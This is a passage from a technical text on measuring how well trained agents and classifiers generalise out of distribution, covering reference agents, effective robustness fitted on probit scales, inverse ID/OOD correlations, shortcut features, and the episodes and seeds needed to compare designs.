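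Three variants of the training also scored 0% there, including one that rewarded the model whenever the checking program accepted a plan. The failed plans were mostly correct in form and seldom broke the rules about when an action is allowed, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. The model had apparently learned how actions work in PDDL but could not direct them towards an unfamiliar goal. Because they tested only two unseen domains and one small model, Belcamino and colleagues regard the result as strong evidence of a severe gap in their own setting, but they don't draw a conclusion about fine-tuning in general.

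### Harder tests and easier tests

The shifted tasks may be harder for any agent, so these drops alone do not show that learning failed to transfer. Jiang and colleagues also tested their agents on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with more boxes than in training, and the agents did worse. Puzzles with more boxes would presumably be harder even for an agent trained on them.

A shifted test can also be easier, which *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* suggests may be the case for its tasks with lower transition probabilities. On those tasks, the model fell short of the best achievable reward by 0%, 6% and 7% for episodes of 5, 10 and 15 steps. The paper calls these figures OOD gaps, but the shortfalls were larger on new tasks from the trained range, at 3%, 15% and 15%. The model did better on the shifted tasks, so the small OOD gaps are poor evidence of robustness.

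A reference agent can separate difficulty from failed transfer. It has the same design and the same amount of training as the agent under test, but it trains on the shifted distribution itself. The researcher then tests it on new cases from that distribution. The OOD gap splits into two parts:

difficulty = ID accuracy − reference accuracy

failed transfer = reference accuracy − OOD accuracy

Suppose an agent's accuracy falls from 90% on the ID test to 70% on the shifted test, and a reference agent trained for the shifted conditions scores 75% there. Of the 20 points lost, 15 are due to difficulty and the other 5 are due to failed transfer. The correction matters just as much when the gap is small. If accuracy falls only from 90% to 88% but the reference agent scores 98%, the shifted test is 8 points easier than the ID test, and the 2-point gap understates a 10-point failure of transfer.

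In the planning study, difficulty could explain most of the 83 points lost on Rover and Briefcase, or none of them. Success in the ten trained domains ranged from 100% in two of them to 16% in Satellite, even though each domain supplied the same number of problems. If Rover and Briefcase are as hard as Satellite, a reference model trained on them would score 16%, and difficulty would account for 67 of the 83 points. If they are as easy as the average trained domain, all 83 points are due to failed transfer. Belcamino and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on either domain, so the split is unknown.

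The ALFWorld results allow a rough estimate of how much of a drop in score comes from failed transfer. The Qwen 2.5-7B model that scored 94.1% on the official test had trained on all six task types, so it can serve as a reference agent for the hard ones. Ferraz and colleagues' figures imply that hard tasks make up about 45% of that test, so the model must have solved at least about 87% of the hard tasks, even if all its failures were on them. The same model, fine-tuned on easy tasks alone, scored 86.3% on easy tasks and 21.3% on hard ones. Unless other training settings differed a good deal between the two versions, failed transfer accounts for almost all of that 65-point drop.

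The names "easy" and "hard" are therefore somewhat misleading. Without fine-tuning or examples, Ministral solved 8% of the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so the hard tasks seem harder for a model with no guidance. But when given four recorded attempts, chosen from records of all the task types, it solved 63% of the easy tasks and 65% of the hard ones.

In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, no agent trained on the withheld task types, but the untrained model's scores give some idea of their difficulty. Before any reinforcement learning, the model averaged 60% on the four types they later used for training and 32% on the two they withheld. A distribution shift can't explain that 28-point difference, so much of the trained agent's 36-point gap may be due to difficulty. Heating and cooling make a cleaner comparison because they seem to have been about equally difficult at the start.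 The untrained model solved 45% of heating tasks and 43% of cooling tasks. After training that included heating but not cooling, it solved 87% of heating tasks and 58% of cooling tasks, and most of this new difference is probably due to failed transfer.

### When the reference agent does worse

Failed transfer can be negative, meaning that agents trained elsewhere do better in the test environment than agents trained in it. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) made noisy versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout in which the game occasionally jumps to a position that the normal rules would not allow. In these noisy games, they compared agents trained in the original games with reference agents trained in the noisy ones. The agents from the original games earned more reward in several of the 60 game variants studied. On one Pac-Man board, this happened at both levels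 of noise, with two learning algorithms and two methods of exploration, in averages over 500 agents. The effect is named after the idea that a tennis player might learn the strokes better indoors before playing in the wind.

If an agent scores 78% on a shifted test and its reference agent scores 75%, failed transfer is −3 points. This is better interpreted as the reference agent learning less than it could have, since an agent can't transfer more than everything. Bono and colleagues found that agents from the original games fell behind when they had explored different situations and actions from the reference agents, but matched or beat them when the exploration was similar. Noise may make it harder to learn which actions work.

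Packer and colleagues also found that agents trained on random parameters sometimes beat default-trained agents on the default version, perhaps because variety made training more stable. Both findings suggest that reference accuracy reflects how well one training method works on the shifted distribution, and may be well below the best accuracy possible there.

A more extreme case comes from the Amidar experiments, in which Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of their altered games, an early use of reference agents. Four of the five earned between 74% and 94% of what the original agent earned in the original game. The fifth, trained in games with one to four of the enemies removed, earned 14%. Fewer enemies should make Amidar easier, so that training run probably went wrong. If this agent were used as a reference, the easiest of the altered games would look like the hardest.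 Training several reference agents from different seeds would guard against this, as would checking whether any other agent has done better on the same test.

For a large model, a reference agent may cost too much to train. If the shift is partly a new mix of familiar cases, a cheaper correction is to calculate how much the new mix alone would change accuracy. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of open rooms and 70% of cluttered ones. If four in five training rooms are open, its ID accuracy is 90%. If four in five test rooms are cluttered, its accuracy would be 75% even if no room contained anything unfamiliar. If it scores 65%, then 15 of the 25 points lost come from the mix and 10 from something else about the test rooms. Demographers make the same adjustment when they compare death rates in populations of different ages. The adjustment requires enough cases of each kind in both distributions,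 so it doesn't work for a withheld task type or a new domain.

### When the training data are unknown

To place a test on the ladder, an evaluator has to know what the agent trained on. In 2018, when companies were beginning to offer reinforcement learning as a service, Witty and colleagues foresaw that an outside evaluator might know the training environment but have no record of the training episodes. A state that the agent does not normally visit may still have come up during training. Unreachable states avoid this problem, because the evaluator can work out from the rules of the game that no episode contained them.

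Almost any task may have appeared in a language model's training text, so withholding a task from fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model. Rover and Briefcase are publicly available planning domains, so the model that failed on them may have encountered both before fine-tuning. ALFWorld dates from 2021 and could also be in the training text of recent models. Qwen3-4B solved 92% of ALFWorld's simplest tasks before Jiang and colleagues trained it there, so it had clearly learned something relevant earlier. In all three experiments with withheld tasks, "unseen" can only mean unseen in fine-tuning. That claim is still useful if researchers state which stage of training it applies to.

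When a developer keeps all of a commercial model's training data secret, evaluators often have no known training distribution from which to measure a shift. They sometimes write new tasks after the model's training cutoff, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. But a new task of a familiar type is only a new instance of that type, and a good score on it is closer to ID accuracy than to OOD accuracy.

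Another approach is to compare a model's accuracy on an original task and an altered one, such as a program before and after its variables are renamed. The drop in accuracy shows how sensitive the model is to that alteration. Calling the drop an OOD gap assumes that the original form was common in training and the altered form was not. Otherwise both scores could be OOD, like those of the classifiers trained on computer-generated pictures and tested on several sets of real photographs.

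A task probably has the strongest claim to being OOD if someone invents it after training, with its own rules and arbitrary names. Belcamino and colleagues have a tool that could help by replacing the name of every action and object with a meaningless symbol and picking new symbols for each problem. Even then, the task may resemble ones the model has seen. A ferry problem without the word "ferry" is still about moving things from one place to another, and a model may have learned from thousands of those.

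## Allowing for accuracy in distribution

Agent A's success rate fell from 90% to 78% and agent B's from 50% to 40%. Which agent looks more robust depends on the formula, because each formula has a built-in assumption about how much an agent should lose from a given starting accuracy. Researchers working on image classifiers measured this loss instead, by running many ordinary classifiers through the same two tests and recording how much a classifier of a given accuracy usually lost. They then judged other classifiers against that record.

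### New test sets and a regular drop

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another standard collection of labelled pictures, by closely following the original collection procedures. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) note in *Accuracy on the Line* that small differences between the old and new sets substantially changed the accuracy of existing classifiers. But when new accuracy was plotted against old, the classifiers lay almost on a straight line, so a classifier's old score closely predicted its new one. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures are not simply harder for everyone.

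Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned this regularity into a measure of robustness. In their example, one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but its lead shrinks from 10 points to 1. They therefore compare a classifier's accuracy on the shifted test with the accuracy that a typical classifier with the same standard score would have there. The difference, called effective robustness, is zero for a classifier that loses the usual amount and positive for one that loses less.

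To find the usual amount, Taori and colleagues used 78 classifiers trained on ImageNet in ordinary ways. They measured 204 classifiers in all, including 86 treated in some way meant to make them robust. Most treatments gave no effective robustness to natural changes in the pictures. Newer architectures did better on shifted pictures, but only by about as much as their higher standard accuracy predicted. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and their advantage was small. The three that Taori and colleagues single out among the more accurate classifiers were 1.1 to 2.1 points above expectation, and another network, trained on 300 million images, was slightly below it.

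A treatment can also raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in a classifier's accuracy on the shifted test when the treatment is applied. One of their shifted tests uses short runs of nearly identical video frames and scores each classifier on its worst frame. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. For one common network, however, such training lowered accuracy on the test by an average of 8.5 points, a relative robustness of −8.5.

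Miller and colleagues then tested how widely the line holds, using more than 3,000 trained models. It held for satellite photographs from later years and for several new collections of everyday objects. Old methods, such as labelling a picture by its nearest neighbour in the training set, followed the same line as deep networks. On one remake of CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but not off it.

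### Fitting a baseline

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect baseline systems that trained on the same distribution but differ in accuracy, and that had no special treatment for robustness.
2. Measure the ID and OOD accuracy of each, and convert both figures with the probit function.
3. Fit a straight line to the converted figures.
4. For the system under study, use the line to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and subtract the prediction from the actual OOD accuracy.

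The probit function, written Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probit of 84% is about 1 because 84% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 1. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probit of 16% is about −1. A straight line through raw accuracies will eventually predict an accuracy below 0% or above 100%, which is impossible. Probits have no such limits, and Miller and colleagues found that the trends were much straighter after the conversion. Some researchers use log-odds instead, with very similar results.

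If the line has slope m and intercept b, then

predicted OOD accuracy = Φ(m × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − predicted OOD accuracy

Here Φ converts a probit, which is a position on the bell curve, back into a percentage. Suppose the slope is 1 and the intercept is −0.4, so the shift lowers a typical system's probit by 0.4.

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit minus 0.4 | Predicted OOD accuracy | OOD gap |
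|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.93 | 97.3% | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81.1% | 8.9 points |
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 44.2% | 15.8 points |

Three systems with these results would all have an effective robustness of zero, although the largest raw gap is nine times the smallest. The gap shrinks again at very low accuracy. A system at 10% would drop to 4.6%, a loss of only 5.4 points. Under this shift, the raw gap therefore makes mediocre systems look more fragile than very good or very bad ones.

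The line predicts an out-of-distribution accuracy of 81.1% for agent A, whose ID accuracy is 90%. A scored 78%, about 3 points below the line. The line predicts 34.5% for B, whose ID accuracy is 50%. B scored 40%, about 5.5 points above the line, so B is more robust than A relative to this baseline.

Another baseline could reverse that ranking. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of −0.2, the predictions would be 75.7% for A and 42.1% for B, which puts A about 2 points above the line and B about 2 points below. Using a slope of 1 means assuming that every system loses the same number of probits, which is close to the assumption behind the log-odds measure. The advantage of fitting a line is that the slope comes from data.

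Measuring the distance in percentage points also brings back some of the original problem. If two systems both fall 0.3 probits below the first line, one with 99% accuracy in distribution is 2.5 points below its predicted accuracy, while one with 60% is 11.4 points below. When systems differ widely in accuracy, comparing their distances in probits is safer. In probits, A is 0.11 below the first line and B is 0.15 above it.

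Miller and colleagues propose a simple model of why such a line might exist. Two classes of data form two round clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's spread, so the probit of its accuracy is s. If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, every classifier's s is multiplied by α/γ, so all of them land on a line with that slope. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 81.5%. The shift may also push the clouds in a random direction, but this hardly affects accuracy, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the one that any given classifier relies on.

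The last step fails if the direction of the push is related to the classifiers under test. Someone who knows the classifiers could choose a direction that lowers the accuracy of some much more than others. Conversely, a classifier that has already been trained on data from the shifted conditions may be above the line.

Bansal and Grover's results show what can go wrong without the conversion to probits. They report an effective robustness of 49.9 points on ObjectNet, a shifted test of objects in varied scenes, for classifiers trained only on computer-generated pictures. If those classifiers were about as accurate there as on ImageNet, at roughly 30%, the baseline must have predicted an accuracy of about −20%. A line fitted to probits cannot predict a negative accuracy, so Bansal and Grover apparently fitted theirs to raw accuracies and extended it far below the range of the standard classifiers.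 Their classifiers trained on both real and generated pictures kept their accuracy on ImageNet and had a more believable average effective robustness of 8.6 points.

### Shifts without a single line

Miller and colleagues, who established the trend, also found exceptions. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. Classifiers with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, up to 95%. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the trend, and a line accounted for only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, a line accounted for 93%, as the model of clouds would predict.

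The way a test is built can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that one network, a ResNet-50, had mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that less accurate networks scored close to chance on it, while the scores of more accurate networks rose steeply, so they had to fit two lines that meet at the ResNet-50. If the designers of an agent benchmark picked shifts that certain agents would fail, as Packer and colleagues did, the line may well bend near those agents.

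Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of the relation between ID and OOD accuracy in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks of nine architectures and used 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. OOD accuracy rose linearly with ID accuracy on only some pairs. On others, networks with nearly identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, every network failed after the shift, or the two accuracies showed no clear relation. A baseline from one pair of datasets therefore can't be used for another. However, Wenzel and colleagues never found that OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and ID accuracy was still the best predictor of OOD accuracy available from a single dataset. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy remains a good strategy.

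Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, dispute that conclusion. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they added versions trained to rely on different features from one another. It also appeared, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets.

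Teney and colleagues then showed how a study could miss an inverse relation. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling patterns disappeared and left a vertical band like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Teney and colleagues think comparing many architectures isn't enough to avoid the problem, because different architectures often learn much the same thing. This is a serious difficulty for anyone comparing agents, because researchers commonly save several versions of an agent and keep the one with the best ID accuracy. If the relation is inverse, they discard the versions that would have done best after the shift.

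Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify one cause of inverse relations. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the right answer. With correct labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together. They then corrupted the labels with a probability of one half. Higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy among networks that had memorised all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The relation was weaker but still positive among networks that had not memorised them all.

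Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using features that are irrelevant to the task. These features may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift that changes many of them at once can cause an error, and the chance of an error grows with the number of irrelevant features the network uses. More training data can make this worse, because at a fixed rate of mislabelling there are more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulations, larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. Agents that learn from recorded attempts might have the same problem if some failures are labelled "success", although Sanyal and colleagues studied only classifiers.

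### Shortcuts and pooled results

A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps in training but has no lasting connection with the right answer. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, from which a model might learn that any animal on grass is a cow. In the grid world, the exit might always be beside a red wall in training and always opposite it in the test. The more an agent relied on the wall, the better it would do in training rooms and the worse in the test. Among agents that differed mainly in how much they relied on the wall, the line would slope downwards.

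So a benchmark on which OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy probably contains few harmful shortcuts of this kind. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks are misspecified because they leave out the shifts in spurious correlations that they exist to test. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), argues that benchmarks that do reverse such correlations don't show a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy.

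Effective robustness depends on a close linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, which is most likely on tests where shortcuts do little damage. The measure still works on those tests, and many practical shifts may be similarly mild. But a high score on such tests is weak evidence of robustness to shifts where relying on shortcuts causes failure.

OOD accuracy can also rise with ID accuracy over a whole test while falling on part of it. Suppose that four-fifths of the large rooms are ordinary and one-fifth have a misleading red wall. A weaker agent succeeds in 80% of small rooms, 70% of ordinary large ones and 40% of misleading ones. The corresponding figures for a stronger agent are 90%, 85% and 20%. Over all the large rooms, the weaker agent scores 64% and the stronger one 72%, so OOD accuracy seems to rise with ID accuracy, but the stronger agent succeeds half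 as often in the misleading rooms.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for cases like this in widely used image benchmarks. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* outlines the method. Salaudeen trained thousands of models, tested them on the shifted data, and picked out examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy got wrong. The researchers set aside the images that models most often misjudged, to avoid confusing misleading images with difficult ones. They report that the remaining subsets sometimes made up over half of the OOD test, and that within them higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy.

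Anyone who searches a large test for examples that good models get wrong will find some by chance. The size of the subsets is therefore more persuasive than their existence, as is the finding that the pictures in a subset share recognisable content. Researchers testing agents should keep separate results for each kind of shifted room, tool or task, and check whether the trend has the same direction in all of them before fitting one line to the combined results.

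### Systems with different training data

An ID test is in distribution only for systems trained on its distribution. If one agent trains in brick-walled rooms and an equally capable agent trains in wooden ones, and both take their ID test in brick rooms, the second agent will probably do somewhat worse because brick is new to it. The line then predicts a low OOD accuracy for the second agent. When that agent does better than predicted in stone-walled rooms, which are new to both, it appears robust only because the ID test was unfamiliar.

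*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in real classifiers. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures from the internet. On the same OOD test, the YFCC models mostly had the higher effective robustness when the ID test came from ImageNet, but the ImageNet models had the higher effective robustness when it came from YFCC.

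Shi and colleagues solve this by using two ID tests at once, one for each training set, and predicting OOD accuracy from both. They fit a plane instead of a line, on the log-odds scale. The plane predicted much better when the two training sets were ImageNet and LAION, another collection of captioned pictures. On one shifted test, ImageNet-R, a line accounted for 22% of the variation among 107 models and a plane for 98%. The average effective robustness of the LAION models fell from 6.0 points to zero. Earlier studies had reported surprisingly high effective robustness in models of this type, and Shi and colleagues think much of it came from using ImageNet as the only ID test.

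Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the correction requires knowing everything that each model was trained on, so it can't be applied directly to models with private training data. They add that a very large training set may include pictures much like those in the "OOD" test, which would make the test less of a shift for some models than for others. Both problems are severe for commercial language-model agents.

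Networks pre-trained on extra data don't always need a separate baseline. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and satellite pictures, these networks were more accurate than networks without pre-training, but the same line related accuracy in distribution to accuracy out of distribution for both groups. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pre-trained networks followed a different line, possibly because they had learned from ImageNet to recognise objects from angles missing from the wildlife training set.

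A system's distance from the line is easier to attribute to its design when all the systems compared have the same training data. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, built a classifier from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise. To label a picture, they add noise to it, have the model predict that noise under each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. This classifier was 79.1% accurate on ImageNet, and they report that it had better effective robustness than conventional classifiers trained on the same data. It may be an exception to Taori and colleagues' finding that architecture adds little robustness beyond what accuracy predicts, and its design differs far more from the standard designs than those differ from one another.

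### Finding enough comparable agents

All these baselines come from image models, which are plentiful and easy to test. Miller and colleagues list fits that each used between 39 and 1,060 models. Comparisons of agents are much smaller. Gumbsch and colleagues compared two memory designs on DoorKey, Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on the easy household tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues evaluated fifteen models.

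A line fitted to only four points is very unstable. For the four ALFWorld models, with the easy tasks as ID and the hard ones as OOD, the line has a slope of 0.73, and Qwen 2.5-7B is about 11 points above it. Without Gemma 3-4B, the weakest model, the slope drops to 0.20 and Qwen 2.5-7B is exactly on the line, so its apparent robustness depended entirely on how badly Gemma 3-4B did.

Success rates near 100% add to the problem, because probits are as unstable there as log-odds are. One failure in 100 episodes gives a probit of 2.33 and two give 2.05, so one unlucky episode can move an agent far along the horizontal axis.

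Someone who trains small agents can produce a larger population by saving versions at intervals during training, or by training some agents in fewer rooms. Image models often stay on one line when researchers vary training in these ways, but in the experiments by Teney and colleagues, versions saved at different points followed a falling curve. Versions from one training run also share a seed and much of what they have learned, so forty of them can't be counted as forty independent agents. For language-model agents, an evaluator can run many different models in the same scaffold, but those models will have different training data, which is the problem Shi and colleagues found.

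Some shifts allow a baseline without any population. In the earlier example of compounding errors, large rooms took three times as many decisions as small ones and every decision was equally risky, so the prediction is a cube:

predicted OOD accuracy = (ID accuracy)³

An agent at 90% should then fall to 73%, and one at 50% to 12.5%. Agents that beat these predictions either recover from mistakes or make fewer of them per decision in large rooms. Agent A does 5 points better than predicted, and agent B does 27.5 points better. The prediction depends on an explicit assumption, which researchers can test by counting errors per decision.

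### The claim that robustness follows from performance

If accuracy predicts robustness closely enough, there may be little reason to measure robustness. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) come close to this position for language models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, presenting each question in 24 ways, for instance by paraphrasing it, changing the worked examples or adding random characters. A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times. Across model-dataset pairs, robustness rose almost one for one with performance, and performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

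Accuracy and consistency are bound to be connected to some degree, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow for this by calculating how often a model would be consistent if its errors fell at random. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, random errors would have left them consistent on 33% to 54% of questions, but they were consistent on 81% to 94%. The models seem to have mastered most of these questions regardless of phrasing. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that models will become robust as they master each task, and that researchers could give less attention to measuring robustness separately.

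Taori and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts most of the variation between systems, but drew the opposite lesson, that researchers must subtract the effect of accuracy before crediting any other factor. The two groups have partly different aims. A developer who only wants an agent to work after a mild shift can reasonably concentrate on raising its accuracy, wherever accuracy after the shift rises with accuracy before it. Someone who wants to know whether one design is more robust than another needs to examine the variation that accuracy doesn't explain, even if it is small.

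The 92.4% is also weaker evidence about designs than it seems. The six datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of the trend arises because models are both more accurate and more consistent on easy tasks. Comparing designs requires holding the task constant, and when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do this, they find large differences in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by 1 point in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. A baseline that used performance alone would predict almost the same consistency for both, leaving most of the 22-point gap unexplained.

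Consistency also differs from a small OOD gap. A model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times counts as consistent. If a model gets 70% of questions right in each of two phrasings, but not the same 70%, it has no gap and is often inconsistent. The study also left out closed models and tool use, and all its changes preserved the meaning of the question. It is therefore reasonable evidence that skilled models tolerate rewording, but it doesn't test whether an agent that is good at its task will cope with larger rooms or a new type of task. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than capability, which is a reason to keep measuring the two separately in agents that do use tools.

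## Attributing a difference in gap to architecture

Suppose agents A and B, whose success rates fell from 90% to 78% and from 50% to 40%, have different architectures. A's OOD gap is 2 points larger, but that alone doesn't show that its architecture makes it more fragile. A may have trained in less varied rooms, which could give it the larger gap even if the two had identical networks. To attribute the difference to architecture, a researcher needs to know how much the gap would change if only the architecture changed. One agent can't have two architectures at once, so the researcher has to compare separate agents that are alike in every other respect.

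### The difference in gaps

| | Small rooms (ID) | Large rooms (OOD) | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Agent B | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| A minus B | 40 points | 38 points | 2 points |

Subtracting B's gap from A's gives the difference in gaps, which is 2 points. Subtracting A's lead in large rooms from its lead in small rooms gives the same number. Statisticians call this an interaction between design and test, because it measures how much the effect of the design depends on the test. Any lead that A has equally in both room sizes cancels out, and so does any difficulty that large rooms add equally for both agents. If both agents had lost 10 points, the interaction would be zero.

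Unfortunately, the interaction also depends on the scale of measurement.

| Scale | A's drop | B's drop | A's drop minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Log-odds | 0.932 | 0.405 | 0.526 |
| Logarithm of the success rate | 0.143 | 0.223 | −0.080 |

On the logarithmic scale, which is the retention ratio in another form, B loses more than A, so the interaction changes sign. The interaction can also be zero on one scale but not on another. If B had scored 38% in large rooms, both agents would have lost 12 points and the interaction in points would be zero, but A's drop in log-odds would still be almost twice B's. An interaction compares the sizes of two drops, and their relative size depends on the scale, even though all three scales rank success rates in the same order.

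Some interactions keep their sign on every such scale. Suppose agent C's success rate falls from 85% in small rooms to 80% in large ones, while A's falls from 90% to 78%. Any scale that places higher success rates higher will show A ahead of C in small rooms and behind it in large ones, so A loses more on all of them. The sign also stays the same when two agents start from exactly the same ID accuracy, or when one improves after the shift and the other gets worse. A and B meet none of these conditions, so a claim about which of them is more robust needs a reason for preferring one scale.

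### What else has to be equal

Even a crossing interaction can't be attributed to the design if the agents also differ in other ways. Researchers should keep the following conditions equal across agents or, where that is impossible, report them.

| Condition | How it can change the gap when the design stays the same |
|---|---|
| Training data | Rooms of 16 by 16 squares are less unusual to an agent that trained in rooms of several sizes. |
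| Training method | Another learning algorithm or reward rule can produce a different policy in the same network. |
| Parameter count | A larger copy of a network may memorise more rooms, or learn a more general rule. |
| Compute | One agent may train for longer or do more calculation before each action. |
| Tuning effort | A researcher may try fifty learning rates for a new design and one for its rival. |
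| Observations | An agent that sees the whole room doesn't have to remember where the door was. |
| Permission to adapt | An agent that practises in large rooms before the test is no longer taking a zero-shot test. |

Some of these conditions conflict. Two networks with the same number of parameters may need very different amounts of computation, so a researcher who equalises one quantity has to report the other. Identical training settings can also be unfair, since a learning rate that suits one network may be a poor choice for another, as it was for the LSTM agent on one MiniGrid task. A better rule is to try the same number of settings for each design and choose among them by ID accuracy, without looking at the OOD results.

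Data used in pre-training counts as training data. If one agent contains an image encoder trained on millions of photographs and the other starts from random weights, a difference in their gaps may be due to the photographs as well as the architecture.

### Crossing, ablation and matching

In a fully crossed experiment, the researcher trains every design on every training set and runs every resulting agent on every test. This prevents a design from looking robust because it happened to face the easier shifts, and shows whether an advantage holds under all the conditions tried. But three designs, four training sets and five tests make 60 cells, and a fixed budget leaves few episodes for each. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) crosses three language models with four scaffolds, but with only 15 tasks per cell, one task changes a cell's score by almost 7 percentage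 points. Crossing also can't identify which part of a design caused a difference in gap if the designs differ in many parts.

In an ablation, the researcher removes or replaces a single component, trains the reduced agent from scratch, and compares its gap with the full agent's. Removing a memory module also removes its parameters, so a fair ablation usually replaces it with a plain module of similar size. The reduced agent may need new training settings too. If an agent has two forms of memory and either can do the other's job, removing one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests each in turn will wrongly conclude that neither matters. An ablation measures a component's contribution to one design, and the same component could contribute more or less in another.

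Matching agents on ID accuracy avoids the problem of scale, because the agent with the lower OOD accuracy then has the larger gap on every scale. The researcher might save several versions of each agent during training and compare the ones that succeed in 85% of small rooms. For the stronger design, that version may be a half-trained agent that nobody would deploy. Matching also removes part of the effect under study if a design is robust because it learns the task better.

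A subtler error comes from luck in the ID test. Suppose that agents of one design usually reach 80% and agents of another usually reach 90%, and the researcher keeps only those that measured 85%. Many of the agents kept from the weaker design were lucky in the test, and many from the stronger design were unlucky. Their true accuracies might be 83% and 87%. If the shift lowers each accuracy by exactly 10 points, they will score 73% and 77% in large rooms, and the gaps will appear to be 12 and 8 points. Testing the chosen agents again in fresh small rooms removes this bias. Measuring effective robustness avoids discarding agents but requires many more of them.

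### How many episodes

Chance alone can easily produce a difference of 2 points. Suppose that the figures for A and B come from 500 independent episodes in each of the four cells. For a true success rate p and n episodes, the measured rate has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the four cells add up:

variance = (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 500 = 0.0015

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.9 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 7.6 points. The difference in gaps could plausibly be anything from −5.6 to 9.6 points, so 2,000 episodes are too few to show which agent lost more.

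To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, the researcher would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7516 / 0.02² ≈ 14,700 episodes per cell

or about 59,000 in all. Here 0.7516 is the sum in brackets above, and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power. The number needed depends on the square of the difference, so a 10-point difference would take only about 590 episodes per cell. If both agents attempt the same rooms, some rooms will be hard for both, and the shared luck cancels out when the researcher compares them.

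In log-odds, the same 2,000 episodes give a difference of 0.53 with a margin of 0.44, so the interval excludes zero and B looks more robust. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore report either a clear difference or none, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

### Why the seed is the unit of analysis

The comparison so far concerns two particular agents. A claim about their designs is broader, because training the same design from another seed produces an agent that behaves differently and probably has a different gap. Running 59,000 episodes with one agent of each design would show which of the two agents loses more performance, but not whether the design or the seed was responsible.

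The trained agent is therefore the unit of analysis, and the number of seeds is the sample size. If a researcher trains k agents of one design and runs each for n episodes on both tests, the average gap has a variance of roughly

V/k + E/(k × n)

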